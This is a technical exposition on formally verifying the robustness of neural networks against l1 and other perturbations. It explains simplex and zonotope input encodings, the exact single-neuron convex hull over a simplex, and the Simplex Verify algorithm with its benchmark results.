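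No affine image of a box or a simplex is an ℓ2 ball in two or more dimensions. Such an image is a polytope, which has finitely many extreme points (points that are not the midpoint of two other points of the set), whereas every surface point of the ball is extreme. Approximations can still be good in the plane. A regular octagon is a zonotope with four generators, and its corners are only about 8% further from the centre than the edge of the disc inside it. An affine image of a Euclidean ball is always an ellipsoid, possibly flattened into fewer dimensions, so it can be a box or an ℓ1 ball only in one dimension.

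The table gives the smallest number of coordinates for an exact encoding, for full-dimensional sets in n ≥ 2 dimensions.

| Input set | From a box | From a simplex | From a Euclidean ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | n | 2ⁿ − 1 | impossible |
| ℓ1 ball, n = 2 | 2 | 3 | impossible |
| ℓ1 ball, n ≥ 3 | impossible | 2n − 1 | impossible |
| ℓ2 ball or ellipsoid | impossible | impossible | n |
| Polytope with k + 1 vertices | only if it is a zonotope | k | impossible |

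### Boxes with linear constraints

A simplex is the box [0, 1]ᵏ with one added constraint, z₁ + … + z_k ≤ 1. This constraint breaks the symmetry that limits zonotopes. More generally, a star set consists of the points c + Gz with Cz ≤ d, where C and d hold any number of linear constraints. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that star sets include all zonotopes but need not be symmetric. Star sets can be non-convex, but verifiers use the convex kind. A constrained zonotope also requires z to lie in [−1, 1]ᵏ. The literature has several more names for nearly the same thing, including "AH-polytope" in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), which lists star sets and constrained zonotopes as alternative names. An affine layer changes c and G but not C and d.

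Every polytope is a constrained zonotope, a result that *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) takes from Scott and colleagues (2016). A polytope given by inequalities Ax ≤ b can be enclosed in a box x = c + Dz with z in [−1, 1]ⁿ, and substituting for x turns the constraints into ADz ≤ b − Ac. This construction doesn't require a list of vertices, so it avoids the 2ⁿ − 1 coordinates needed to write a box as the image of a simplex. Extra coordinates can, however, reduce the number of constraints. The ℓ1 ball for 784 pixels needs 2⁷⁸⁴ inequalities in the pixels, but in the 1,568 coordinates of the simplex map it needs only the lower bounds zᵢ ≥ 0 and one further inequality.

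The disadvantage is that concretization over a constrained box usually has no closed formula. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes NNV and nnenum, two verifiers built on star sets, as relying on linear programming. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022), even checking whether a constrained zonotope is empty requires a linear program. A verifier can drop the constraints and still obtain a sound bound, but the bound may be much looser. In the ℓ1 encoding, dropping the single constraint on the sum leaves the box [0, 1]²ᵐ. Each pixel can then change by up to ε in either direction independently of the others, so the box's affine image is the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

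The constraints can store facts discovered later in the network. Koller and colleagues describe a zonotope as the shadow of a higher-dimensional cube. The layers change the shadow but not the cube, except to add coordinates for approximation errors, so the verifier can translate a condition on the output into one on the input. In their example, z lies in the square [−1, 1]², the first output of the network is 1 + ½z₁ − ½z₂, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. An unsafe input must therefore satisfy z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1, which leaves a triangle with one eighth of the square's area. The verifier only has to examine this triangle, because the rest of the square is safe. A split on the sign of a preactivation works the same way, because W′z + b′ ≥ 0 is a set of linear constraints on z.

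### Products of norm balls

A base set can also combine different norms. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, extend zonotopes to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations and call the result a multi-norm zonotope. Its points have the form

x = c + Au + Bv, with ‖u‖_p ≤ 1 and every entry of v in [−1, 1].

Since u and v vary independently, the minimum of aᵀx is aᵀc − ‖Aᵀa‖_q − ‖Bᵀa‖₁. The coordinates of u describe the input perturbation, and those of v represent the errors introduced when the verifier replaces activations with affine functions. Each of these errors has its own range, regardless of the input norm.

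The two-neuron example shows what the mixture gains. Over the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin, both preactivations lie in [−√2, √2]. On this interval, the ReLU output lies between half the preactivation and that half plus √2/2. The verifier can therefore write

h₁ = ½(x₁ + x₂) + 0.354 + 0.354v₁ and h₂ = ½(x₁ − x₂) + 0.354 + 0.354v₂,

so that the margin 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ is about 1.793 − x₁ − 0.354(v₁ + v₂). Its minimum with x in the disc and v in the square is 1.793 − 1 − 0.707 ≈ 0.09, the same value as in the earlier table. With the enclosing square in place of the disc, the bound would be −0.5.

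Bonaert and colleagues built their verifier, DeepT, for Transformers, so they also had to find relaxations for two operations that simple ReLU networks lack, the softmax function and products of two varying vectors. They report average certified radii 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. DeepT's new relaxations also contribute to this gain, so it cannot be credited to the encoding alone. They also certified long sequences of words in which each word could be replaced by any of its synonyms, where checking all combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. Singh and colleagues object that none of DeepT's relaxations describes the neuron hull exactly.

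Control engineers have a related construction for tracking the possible states of a system. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) replaces the ℓ∞ norm in the definitions of zonotopes and constrained zonotopes with other norms. The resulting family of sets is closed under affine maps, sums and intersections, but the descriptions of the sets grow during a long computation, much as they do for zonotopes.

### What changes when z replaces x

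Most of the differences have little effect on a single bound but a considerable effect on branch and bound. The number of coordinates may fall, as with the brightness change, or rise. It doubles for the ℓ1 ball, and for text it equals the vocabulary size, regardless of the embedding dimension. Splitting the input set becomes less effective as coordinates are added, because each cut restricts only one of them.

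Several z may give the same x. In the ℓ1 encoding with two pixels, x₀ comes from z = 0 but also from z = (½, ½, 0, 0), which uses half the budget to raise the first pixel and half to lower it again. This does not affect the minimum, and any counterexample z still gives a counterexample x. However, a verifier that splits on z may examine some inputs twice. If it cuts the simplex at z₁ = ½, the two halves map to regions that overlap in one eighth of the diamond's area. Splitting on the pixel value instead avoids this overlap.

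Bounding a coordinate of z restricts whatever that coordinate measures. In a bag-of-words model, limiting the coordinate for "sugar" to at most 0.1 leaves the texts in which at most one word in ten is "sugar". In a zonotope, the coordinate measures movement along a generator, which may change many pixels together. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) splits the range of such a coordinate in two, replacing the coordinate with 0.5 + 0.5z′ in one half and −0.5 + 0.5z″ in the other, where z′ and z″ again range over [−1, 1]. Each half is a zonotope with a shifted centre and one generator half as long as before. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) fixes coordinates to single values. For example, with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 2) and (0, 1), setting the first coordinate to −1 moves the centre to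 (−1, −2) and leaves only the second generator.

Absorbing G can also destroy the structure of a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments by Singh and colleagues starts with a convolution from 3 colour channels to 8 channels, with 4 × 4 filters and only 384 weights. Written out as a matrix, W has 2,048 rows and 3,072 columns, while W′ has 6,144 columns and about 12.6 million entries, nearly all of them zero. The ℓ1 map does not require this expansion, because if the raising and lowering coordinates form two separate images, the new layer is again a convolution, with six input channels and each filter appearing once as εK and once as −εK. Only the bias grows, from 8 numbers to 2,048, because Wx₀ differs from one position to the next.

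For a general G, the columns of W′ have no such pattern. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* therefore stores the centre and every generator as images and applies the convolution to each. This takes one convolution per generator, which is negligible for a brightness change but not for the hull of 1,000 images.

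## The exact convex hull of one neuron over a simplex

The convex hull of a neuron preserves the relationship that the triangle relaxation discards between the input vector and the output. The hull is complicated over most input sets, but over a simplex it needs only one upper bound, the same number as the triangle relaxation.

### The theorem and its proof

Let x range over the simplex in n dimensions, whose vertices are the origin and the unit vectors e₁, …, eₙ. Let σ be a convex activation function, such as ReLU or its smooth variant softplus, log(1 + e^z). Singh and colleagues proved that the neuron hull is the set H of all points (x, y) with x in the simplex and

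σ(w·x + b) ≤ y ≤ σ(b) + Σ xᵢ (σ(wᵢ + b) − σ(b)).

The lower bound is the neuron's output. The upper bound is the affine function that matches this output at every vertex, so it equals σ(b) at the origin and σ(wᵢ + b) at eᵢ. For ReLU, the lower bound consists of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b. The triangle relaxation has the same two constraints, so it differs from the hull only in its upper bound.

The proof compares H with the neuron's graph, the set of all pairs (x, σ(w·x + b)). H is convex because its lower bound is convex and its upper bound is affine. It is therefore the convex hull of the graph if every linear function α·x + βy has the same maximum over H as over the graph. The proof checks this separately for positive, negative and zero β.

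1. **β > 0.** On the graph, the function equals α·x + βσ(w·x + b). This is convex in x, and a convex function on a simplex is largest at a vertex. Over H, the maximum puts y at its upper bound, which leaves an affine function of x, also largest at a vertex. The upper bound equals the neuron's output at the vertices, so the two maxima agree.
2. **β < 0.** Over H, the maximum puts y at its lower bound, which is the neuron's output. The two maxima agree again.
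3. **β = 0.** The output y drops out, and both maxima equal the maximum of α·x over the simplex.

One upper bound is enough because each point of a simplex is a weighted average of the vertices in only one way. The weight of eᵢ is xᵢ, and the origin has the remaining weight. The upper bound is the average, with these same weights, of the neuron's outputs at the vertices. In a box, most points are weighted averages of the corners in many ways, and the hull has to allow for all of them.

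### A worked example

Singh and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a ReLU neuron that has weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −1.25. At the vertices (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), its preactivations are −1.25, 0.75 and −0.25, so its outputs are 0, 0.75 and 0. The upper bound of the hull is therefore

y ≤ 0.75x₁.

The triangle relaxation uses only the interval [−1.25, 0.75], which gives

y ≤ (0.75/2)(2x₁ + x₂) = 0.75x₁ + 0.375x₂.

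A verifier that accepts only boxes must enclose the simplex in the unit square. This adds the corner (1, 1), where the output is 1.75. The neuron's exact hull over the square has two upper bounds, 1.75x₁ and 0.75x₁ + x₂. The table compares the largest output each relaxation allows.

| Input | True output | Hull over the simplex | Triangle with the simplex interval | Exact hull over the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
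| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.875 |

The point (0.5, 0.5) is the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the outputs average 0.375. It is also the midpoint of (0, 0) and (1, 1), where they average 0.875, and a hull over the square must include this higher value. So the square's hull is looser than the triangle at (0.5, 0.5) but tighter at (0, 1). The simplex hull is at least as tight as both everywhere on the simplex.

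### What the gap to the triangle depends on

Both upper bounds are affine, so the difference between them is largest at a vertex. Let v be the preactivation at some vertex, and let l < 0 < u be the smallest and largest preactivations over the simplex. Singh and colleagues calculate that the triangle's bound exceeds the hull's at this vertex by

- −l(u − v)/(u − l) if v ≥ 0,
- u(v − l)/(u − l) if v < 0.

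This is the height of the triangle above the ReLU at v. It is zero at v = l and v = u and largest at v = 0. In the example, the vertex (0, 1) has v = −0.25, so the gap is 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375. The triangle is exact if every vertex has preactivation l or u, and loosest if some vertex has a preactivation near zero.

Singh and colleagues describe the gap as proportional to the variance of the weights, which is only loosely true. A neuron with half its weights at 2 and half at 0 has a large variance, but its gap is zero for any bias. Doubling the weights and the bias doubles the gap but quadruples the variance. The gap depends on whether some weights lie between the extremes, and on how close the bias brings the corresponding preactivations to zero.

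For an ℓ1 ball, which is the image of a simplex, the gap between the triangle and the hull reflects the budget that the pixels share. Suppose a neuron has weight 2 on one pixel and 0 on another, its preactivation at x₀ is 0, and the budget ε is 1. The preactivation then ranges over [−2, 2]. If an attacker uses the whole budget on the second pixel, the output stays at 0, but the triangle allows an output of 1. The hull allows only 0 because no budget is left to change the first pixel.

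Part of the gap can be an artefact of the encoding. In the earlier example with x₀ = (0.6, 0.2) and ε = 0.5, the second neuron has weights of equal magnitude on both pixels, so the two relaxations differ only at the origin of the simplex, where the upper bound is 0.4 for the hull and 0.45 for the triangle. But the origin and z = (½, ½, 0, 0) both represent x₀, and the hull's bound at the second point is also 0.45. The hull therefore bounds the neuron no more tightly than the triangle as a function of the pixels in this example.

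### Why a box needs so many inequalities

The convex hull of a neuron over a box was known before the hull over a simplex. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette et al., 2018) derives it using an auxiliary variable that indicates whether the neuron is on. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) describes it with inequalities in the inputs and the output alone.

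Over a box, the triangle can be much looser than the hull. Anderson and colleagues give an example with n inputs between −γ and γ, where n is even, all weights are 1 and the bias is 0. At the corner where the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, the hull allows only the true output, 0. The triangle allows outputs up to γn/2, which is 392 for γ = 1 and 784 inputs. Over a simplex, if all weights lie between −1 and 1, the gap between the triangle and the hull is at most ½ for any number of inputs, because u − l is at most 2.

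We can derive the inequalities on the unit box with non-negative weights, because replacing xᵢ by 1 − xᵢ reverses the sign of a negative weight. The hull's upper bound at x is the highest average output over all ways of writing x as a weighted average of corners. Because σ is convex, raising two inputs together increases the output by at least as much as the two separate increases combined. The highest average therefore comes from nested corners, such as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where each corner after the first changes one more input from 0 to 1.

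Sorting the coordinates of x from largest to smallest gives the order in which to switch the inputs on. Each of the n! possible orders defines a simplex with n + 1 corners, and together these simplices fill the box, forming the Kuhn triangulation. On each simplex, an affine function interpolates the neuron's outputs at its corners, and the hull's upper bound is the smallest of these functions. In the example, the order x₁ ≥ x₂ gives 0.75x₁ + x₂ and the order x₂ ≥ x₁ gives 1.75x₁. The input simplex is not one of the pieces, because no order passes through both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

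For ReLU, many orders produce the same inequality. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a neuron with n nonzero weights that is unstable over the box has between n and ⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉) distinct upper bounds, where C denotes the binomial coefficient. Some neurons attain each limit.

| Inputs n | Simplices in the box | Upper bounds over the box (ReLU) | Upper bounds over a simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
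| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 to 1,260 | 1 |
| 100 | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 100 to about 5 × 10³⁰ | 1 |
| 784 | about 3 × 10¹⁹³⁰ | 784 to about 10²³⁷ | 1 |

A box and a single simplex are both products of simplices, since an interval is a simplex with two vertices and a box is a product of n intervals. In the formulation of Anderson and colleagues, which keeps the auxiliary variable, the number of upper bounds is at most the product of the simplices' vertex counts. This limit is 2ⁿ for a box and n + 1 for a single simplex, where eliminating the auxiliary variable leaves just one upper bound. For a text with ten word positions and five candidate words for each, the limit is 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

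### How a verifier finds a violated inequality

A verifier can avoid listing all the upper bounds by starting with a loose relaxation, solving it and adding only a bound that the solution violates. Finding such a bound, or confirming that none exists, is called the separation problem. For a general convex activation, sorting the coordinates of x identifies the tightest upper bound at x.

For a ReLU over a box, let Lᵢ be the endpoint of input i's range that lowers the preactivation, and Uᵢ the endpoint that raises it. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use a four-step procedure to check a point (x, y) that lies in the box and already satisfies the lower bounds.

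1. Set every input to Uᵢ, which gives the largest preactivation, u.
2. Rank the inputs by (xᵢ − Lᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ), their position within the range.
3. Starting with the lowest position, move inputs to Lᵢ for as long as the preactivation stays non-negative. Call the set of moved inputs I and the remaining preactivation ℓ(I). Let h be the next input, whose move would make the preactivation negative.
4. Test whether y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h), with the sum over I.

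If the test fails, this is the most violated inequality. Otherwise the point lies in the hull.

In the example over the unit square, suppose the point to check is x = (0.6, 0.3) with y = 0.8. The preactivation is 1.75 at the corner (1, 1). Moving x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0.75, and moving x₁ to 0 as well would lower it to −1.25. The set I therefore contains only the second input, h is the first, and the inequality is y ≤ x₂ + 0.75x₁, which equals 0.75 at this x. The point violates this inequality, although the triangle relaxation over the square would allow y up to 0.875.

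A full sort, which takes on the order of n log n operations, is unnecessary. The task is a fractional knapsack problem in which the preactivation must be lowered by exactly u with the smallest total penalty, and partial moves are allowed. Solving it requires only the cutoff between the moved inputs and the rest, which a weighted-median algorithm finds in time proportional to n.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use the procedure in two methods. The slower one solves a linear program over the triangles, adds the most violated inequality for each preceding neuron and solves again. The faster one uses only bound propagation. After the backward pass, it runs forward through the relaxed network to reconstruct the activations that attain the bound. Wherever these violate an inequality of a neuron's hull, it replaces that neuron's upper bound, and then it repeats the backward pass.

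Anderson and colleagues describe a compact formulation that replaces the long list of inequalities with extra variables, splitting the input into one part for the neuron being on and another for it being off. Every neuron then needs its own copy of its inputs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons with 784 inputs adds 785,000 continuous variables instead of 1,000. They found that adding violated inequalities was much more efficient. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) describes a compromise that divides a neuron's inputs into groups. One group per input recovers the neuron hull, and fewer groups give a smaller but looser relaxation.

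A simplex requires neither separation nor extra variables. The verifier evaluates σ at n + 1 preactivations and has the whole upper bound.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues introduced the term "convex relaxation barrier" for the limit on methods that relax each activation function separately. With fixed preactivation intervals, no such method can give a tighter bound than the linear program over the triangles. They also proved that the dual of the original, non-convex problem has the same optimal value as this relaxation, so solving the dual instead doesn't tighten the bound.

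Whether the barrier applies depends on which relation is relaxed. Salman and colleagues consider the relation between a neuron's preactivation and its output, for which the triangle is optimal, and they place the hull of Anderson and colleagues outside their framework. That hull relaxes the relation between the neuron's input vector and its output, so it can be tighter than the triangle while still treating one neuron at a time. On six of seven test networks, the faster method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues verified more images than the linear program over the triangles, and in less time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) still describes single-neuron relaxation in general as limited by the barrier, but the barrier limits only relaxations that start from the preactivation.

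### Several neurons and other activations

The hull is exact for one neuron, but the combined hulls of several neurons in a layer can still be loose. Suppose a layer contains two copies of the example neuron, with outputs h₁ and h₂. These outputs are always equal, but at x = (0.625, 0) the hull allows any output from 0 to 0.469, so the relaxation permits h₁ = 0.469 and h₂ = 0. The triangle relaxation permits the same difference, so the hull is no improvement in this example.

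A network with one hidden layer has no such loss if every hidden output lowers the margin, because the verifier then needs only the upper bounds. Their weighted sum is affine and matches the true margin at every vertex of the simplex, so the minimum is exact. Over a box, the minimum may not be exact. For three inputs in [0, 1], take the six neurons max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ), one for each ordered pair. Their outputs sum to at most 2, but at (½, ½, ½) the upper bound from each hull is ½, so the bounds sum to 3.

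Multi-neuron relaxations address this problem by constraining several outputs jointly, but they take more time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* therefore proposes computing joint bounds only for a small subset of neurons chosen by a heuristic. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining joint bounds with their own inequalities, which don't use correlations between neurons of the same layer.

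The theorem also requires a convex activation. The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is convex for negative z and concave for positive z. With one input in [0, 1], weight 4 and bias 0, its outputs at the vertices are 0.5 and 0.982. Interpolating between them gives 0.741 at x = ½, but the true output is 0.881, so the formula's upper bound would be invalid. A verifier that used it could certify a network that isn't robust.

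*Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) extends the neuron hull over boxes to S-shaped activations. On an interval, the smallest concave function above an S-shaped curve follows a straight line from the left end to a tie point, then follows the curve. Over the unit box with positive weights, the hull's upper bound equals the neuron's output wherever the preactivation is at or above the tie point. Next to this region, the bound is linear. Elsewhere, the formula scales the input x until its largest coordinate is 1, which moves it to a face of the box with one dimension fewer, and applies the same rule there.

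The recursion needs at most n one-dimensional calculations. For convex activations, it reduces to the sorting formula. Carrasco and Muñoz found no comparably simple formula for the S-shaped case, because the bound depends on outputs at points other than the corners and because the tie point can change from face to face.

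## Carrying the simplex through a deep network

The short formula for the neuron hull applies only when a neuron's inputs range over a simplex. The first layer meets this condition once the verifier has rewritten the input set as a simplex. The second layer receives the outputs of the first, which usually form a complicated, non-convex set. Singh and colleagues enclose that set in a new simplex and repeat the step after each hidden layer. They call this simplex propagation, and their verifier, Simplex Verify, combines it with bound propagation.

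### Bounding the sum of a layer's outputs

Let a layer compute h(x) = max(0, Wx + b) for x in the simplex of dimension n. Its outputs are non-negative, so to place them in a simplex the verifier only needs a limit on their sum. Each output is a convex function of x, so the sum is convex too, and a convex function on a simplex is largest at a vertex. This gives

Σ hᵢ(x) ≤ S, where S = max(Σ hᵢ(0), Σ hᵢ(e₁), …, Σ hᵢ(eₙ)).

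The preactivations at eⱼ are column j of W plus the bias, so the whole computation for a dense layer takes about one operation per weight. The verifier then rescales two layers.

1. It divides W and b by S. Since max(0, z/S) = max(0, z)/S, every output shrinks by the factor S, and the outputs now sum to at most 1.
2. It multiplies the next layer's weights by S and leaves that layer's bias alone, so the next preactivations are the same as before.

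The network still computes the same function, but the next layer's input now lies in a simplex, so the hull formula applies to its neurons. The rescaling works because dividing a ReLU's preactivation by S also divides its output by S. Softplus lacks this property, so the verifier would have to divide its output directly. The rescaled activation would still be convex, as the theorem requires.

### A gain and a loss

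Take two neurons over the two-dimensional simplex, with outputs

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The outputs sum to 0 at the origin and to 1 at the other two vertices, so S = 1. Intervals give each output the range [0, 1], which allows a sum of 2. At most one output is positive at a time, so the reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) fill the two line segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The simplex is the convex hull of these segments, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

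The gain appears in the next layer. Suppose its neurons are

g₁ = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ − 1.25) and g₂ = max(0, ½h₂),

and the margin is m = 0.8 − g₁ − g₂. The neuron g₁ has the weights and bias of the worked example in the previous section, so its hull gives g₁ ≤ 0.75h₁. The neuron g₂ is always on and equals ½h₂. Together they give m ≥ 0.8 − 0.75h₁ − 0.5h₂, which is at least 0.05 on the simplex. This is also the true minimum, so the network is robust and the verifier proves it. The triangle relaxation, even with the exact interval [−1.25, 0.75], gives only g₁ ≤ 0.75h₁ + 0.375h₂. The lower bound on m then falls to −0.075 and the proof fails.

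Now let both neurons of the first layer compute max(0, x₁). At the vertex (1, 0) their outputs sum to 2, so S = 2. The outputs are always equal and never exceed 1, but the propagated simplex contains the point (2, 0), which the network cannot produce and the intervals exclude. In the actual network, a next-layer neuron max(0, h₁ − h₂) always outputs 0, but its maximum is 1 over the intervals and 2 over the propagated simplex. The error carries forward because the verifier computes the next layer's S at vertices such as (2, 0).

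Constant offsets cause a similar loss. If the outputs are 10 + x₁ and 10 + x₂, then S = 21 and the simplex has a corner at (21, 0), although neither output leaves the range [10, 11]. This is probably common for small ℓ1 balls around an image, where many first-layer neurons stay active and barely change. The verifier could subtract 10 from each output and correct the next layer's bias. This leaves x₁ and x₂, which exactly fill a simplex with S = 1. Singh and colleagues mention adding a constant only as a way to make negative outputs non-negative.

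The bound is also looser when the outputs have different scales. For example, the outputs 100x₁ and x₂ give S = 100, which lets the second output rise to 100. Dividing each output by its own maximum would avoid this, since the sum of the rescaled outputs is still convex.

### The Simplex Verify algorithm

In the first layer, the hull's upper bound is at least as tight as the triangle's everywhere on the simplex. In later layers either may be tighter, because the hull formula is exact only for the propagated simplex and not for the outputs that the network can produce. Simplex Verify therefore keeps both. If u(x) is the triangle's upper bound on a neuron and u′(x) the hull's, the algorithm uses

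h ≤ ā u(x) + (1 − ā) u′(x), with ā between 0 and 1.

Any such mixture of two valid bounds is also valid. The lower bound is a(w·x + b), with a between 0 and 1, as in α-CROWN. Each neuron has its own a and ā. Once the verifier has the preactivation intervals and the rescaled layers, it proceeds as follows.

1. It runs a backward pass from the margin to the input, using a neuron's lower bound where its output has a positive coefficient and the mixed upper bound where the coefficient is negative.
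2. It concretizes the result over the input simplex, which gives a lower bound on the margin.
3. It computes the gradient of this bound with respect to all the weights a and ā, moves them in the direction that raises the bound, clips them to [0, 1] and starts again from step 1.

For the margin 0.8 − g₁ − g₂, the mixed bound on g₁ is 0.75h₁ + 0.375āh₂. With the first layer's hull bounds h₁ ≤ x₁ and h₂ ≤ x₂, the backward pass gives

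m ≥ 0.8 − max(0.75, 0.5 + 0.375ā).

At ā = 1 the bound is −0.075. Gradient steps that lower ā raise the bound until it reaches 0.05 at ā = 2/3, and lowering ā further doesn't change it. For the neuron max(0, h₁ − h₂) fed by two copies of x₁, the best choice is ā = 1. A backward pass shows that the neuron's preactivation is always 0, so the interval-based upper bound is 0, whereas the hull over the propagated simplex only gives the upper bound h₁.

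An iteration takes about as much computation as two ordinary backward passes, twice as much as an α-CROWN iteration. In the triangle's upper bound, each input's coefficient is a multiple of its weight wⱼ, so the bound can reuse the layer's own matrix. The hull's coefficient is σ(wⱼ + b) − σ(b), which requires a second matrix.

The backward pass uses the propagated simplices to derive the hull bounds, but it doesn't require the hidden outputs to stay inside those simplices. A linear program can enforce this constraint, so it may find a higher bound.

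### Results for ℓ1 balls

In 2021, Singh and colleagues published measurements on convolutional classifiers for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Most of the classifiers were trained with SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that alters only some of the pixels at each step. The tests used the whole MNIST test set and 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images. The triangle baseline is the same program without the hull bound. In the table, "under attack" is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a SLIDE attack, which is an upper limit on the share that any verifier can prove robust.

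| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Under attack | Triangles | Simplex Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide | 4,804 | 0.35 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 3,172 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 6,244 | 0.5 | 77.0% | 17.9% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide, ordinary training | 6,244 | 0.5 | 73.3% | 13.5% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 6,756 | 0.5 | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 Medium | 16,634 | 0.5 | 80.5% | 48.8% | 59.4% |
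| CIFAR-10 Big | 49,402 | 0.2 | 82.3% | 60.0% | 66.4% |

Both methods took between 0.04 and 0.06 seconds per image. Because each iteration of Simplex Verify takes more computation, it ran for three iterations and the baseline for six.

These gains are large, but on MNIST more than half of the images remain undecided, with neither an adversarial example from the attack nor a proof from the verifier. The radius is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.35 is about a third of the change from black to white in a single pixel. Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ1 radius of about 1.88 on another MNIST network, which is more than five times as large, so the percentages depend on the network and perhaps on how its inputs are scaled. The encoding also includes images with pixel values outside the valid range, which may prevent some proofs.

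Singh and colleagues also solved the relaxations to optimality with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear programs. With the hull bounds, Gurobi verified 45.2% on MNIST and 48.6% on CIFAR-10 Base. Across five networks it gained at most 1.3 percentage points over Simplex Verify, so three gradient steps, without the simplex constraints on hidden outputs, come close to the best bound that the relaxation can give. Gurobi took about 23 seconds per image on Base and 72 on MNIST, and did not finish within five minutes on Medium and Big. Part of the difference in speed between the two methods comes from hardware, since Gurobi ran on four processor threads and Simplex Verify on a graphics card. In the paper's text, the hull's gain in the Gurobi runs is up to 16.5 points, but the largest gain in its table is 14.5.

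All the methods shared the same preactivation intervals, which came from 20 iterations of the triangle baseline, and the comparison covers only the final bound. The 0.04 seconds therefore probably leave out the time spent computing the intervals, usually the slowest part of bound propagation. Sharing the intervals isolates what the hull adds to the last step, but it restricts both methods. Hull bounds could also have tightened the intervals, which would have improved the bounds at every later layer. Unlike full α-CROWN, the baseline could not adjust the intervals together with the final bound, so the hull's gain over the full method may be smaller than the 13.6 points measured on MNIST.

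The experiments also did not include branch and bound, although β-CROWN already existed. Verified accuracy counts bounds of −0.01 and −10 as the same failure, even though branch and bound may need only a few splits to close the first gap and thousands to close the second. Tighter bounds should therefore help a complete verifier on images that neither method settled here, but Singh and colleagues did not measure this. *FocusBranch* (2026) has since applied branch and bound to the ℓ0 ball.

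### Comparison with the hull over a box

Active Set, a solver by De Palma and colleagues, uses the neuron hull over a box, which can have exponentially many inequalities. It works on the dual problem, starting with multipliers for the triangle constraints only. Periodically, it searches for the most violated hull inequality of each neuron, adds multipliers for these inequalities and continues with gradient steps. Its memory use therefore depends only on how many inequalities it has added.

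Active Set can't derive inequalities from a simplex, so Singh and colleagues let it use the unit cube for the first layer and the shared intervals for later layers. They ran 500 iterations with the triangle constraints and another 100 with two extra inequalities per neuron.

| Network | Triangles | Active Set | Simplex Verify | Active Set time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Wide | 31.0% | 43.0% | 44.6% | 4.45 s |
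| CIFAR-10 Base | 33.6% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 4.63 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 17.9% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 4.60 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide, ordinary training | 13.5% | 20.9% | 22.4% | 4.63 s |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 10.8% | 10.9% | 13.4% | 7.00 s |

Simplex Verify is better than Active Set on every network, but on all except Deep the margin is small compared with the gain both methods make over triangles. On MNIST, Active Set achieves 12.0 of the 13.6 points without using the simplex in its hull inequalities, so most of the improvement there seems to come from relaxing each neuron over its input vector instead of its preactivation. The simplex mainly saves time, by a factor of about 100, because it removes the search for violated inequalities. It is unknown how Active Set would do with fewer iterations.

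The Deep network has four convolutional layers and Wide has two, but they have nearly the same number of neurons. The gain over triangles falls from 10.9 points on Wide to 2.6 on Deep. The simplices may loosen as they pass through more layers, but triangles and box hulls also do badly on Deep, and results from one deep network aren't enough to separate the causes. Singh and colleagues say their method extends to residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, but they report no ℓ1 tests on them. They suggest combining the hull bounds for boxes and simplices, which seems promising because the two lose accuracy in different places.

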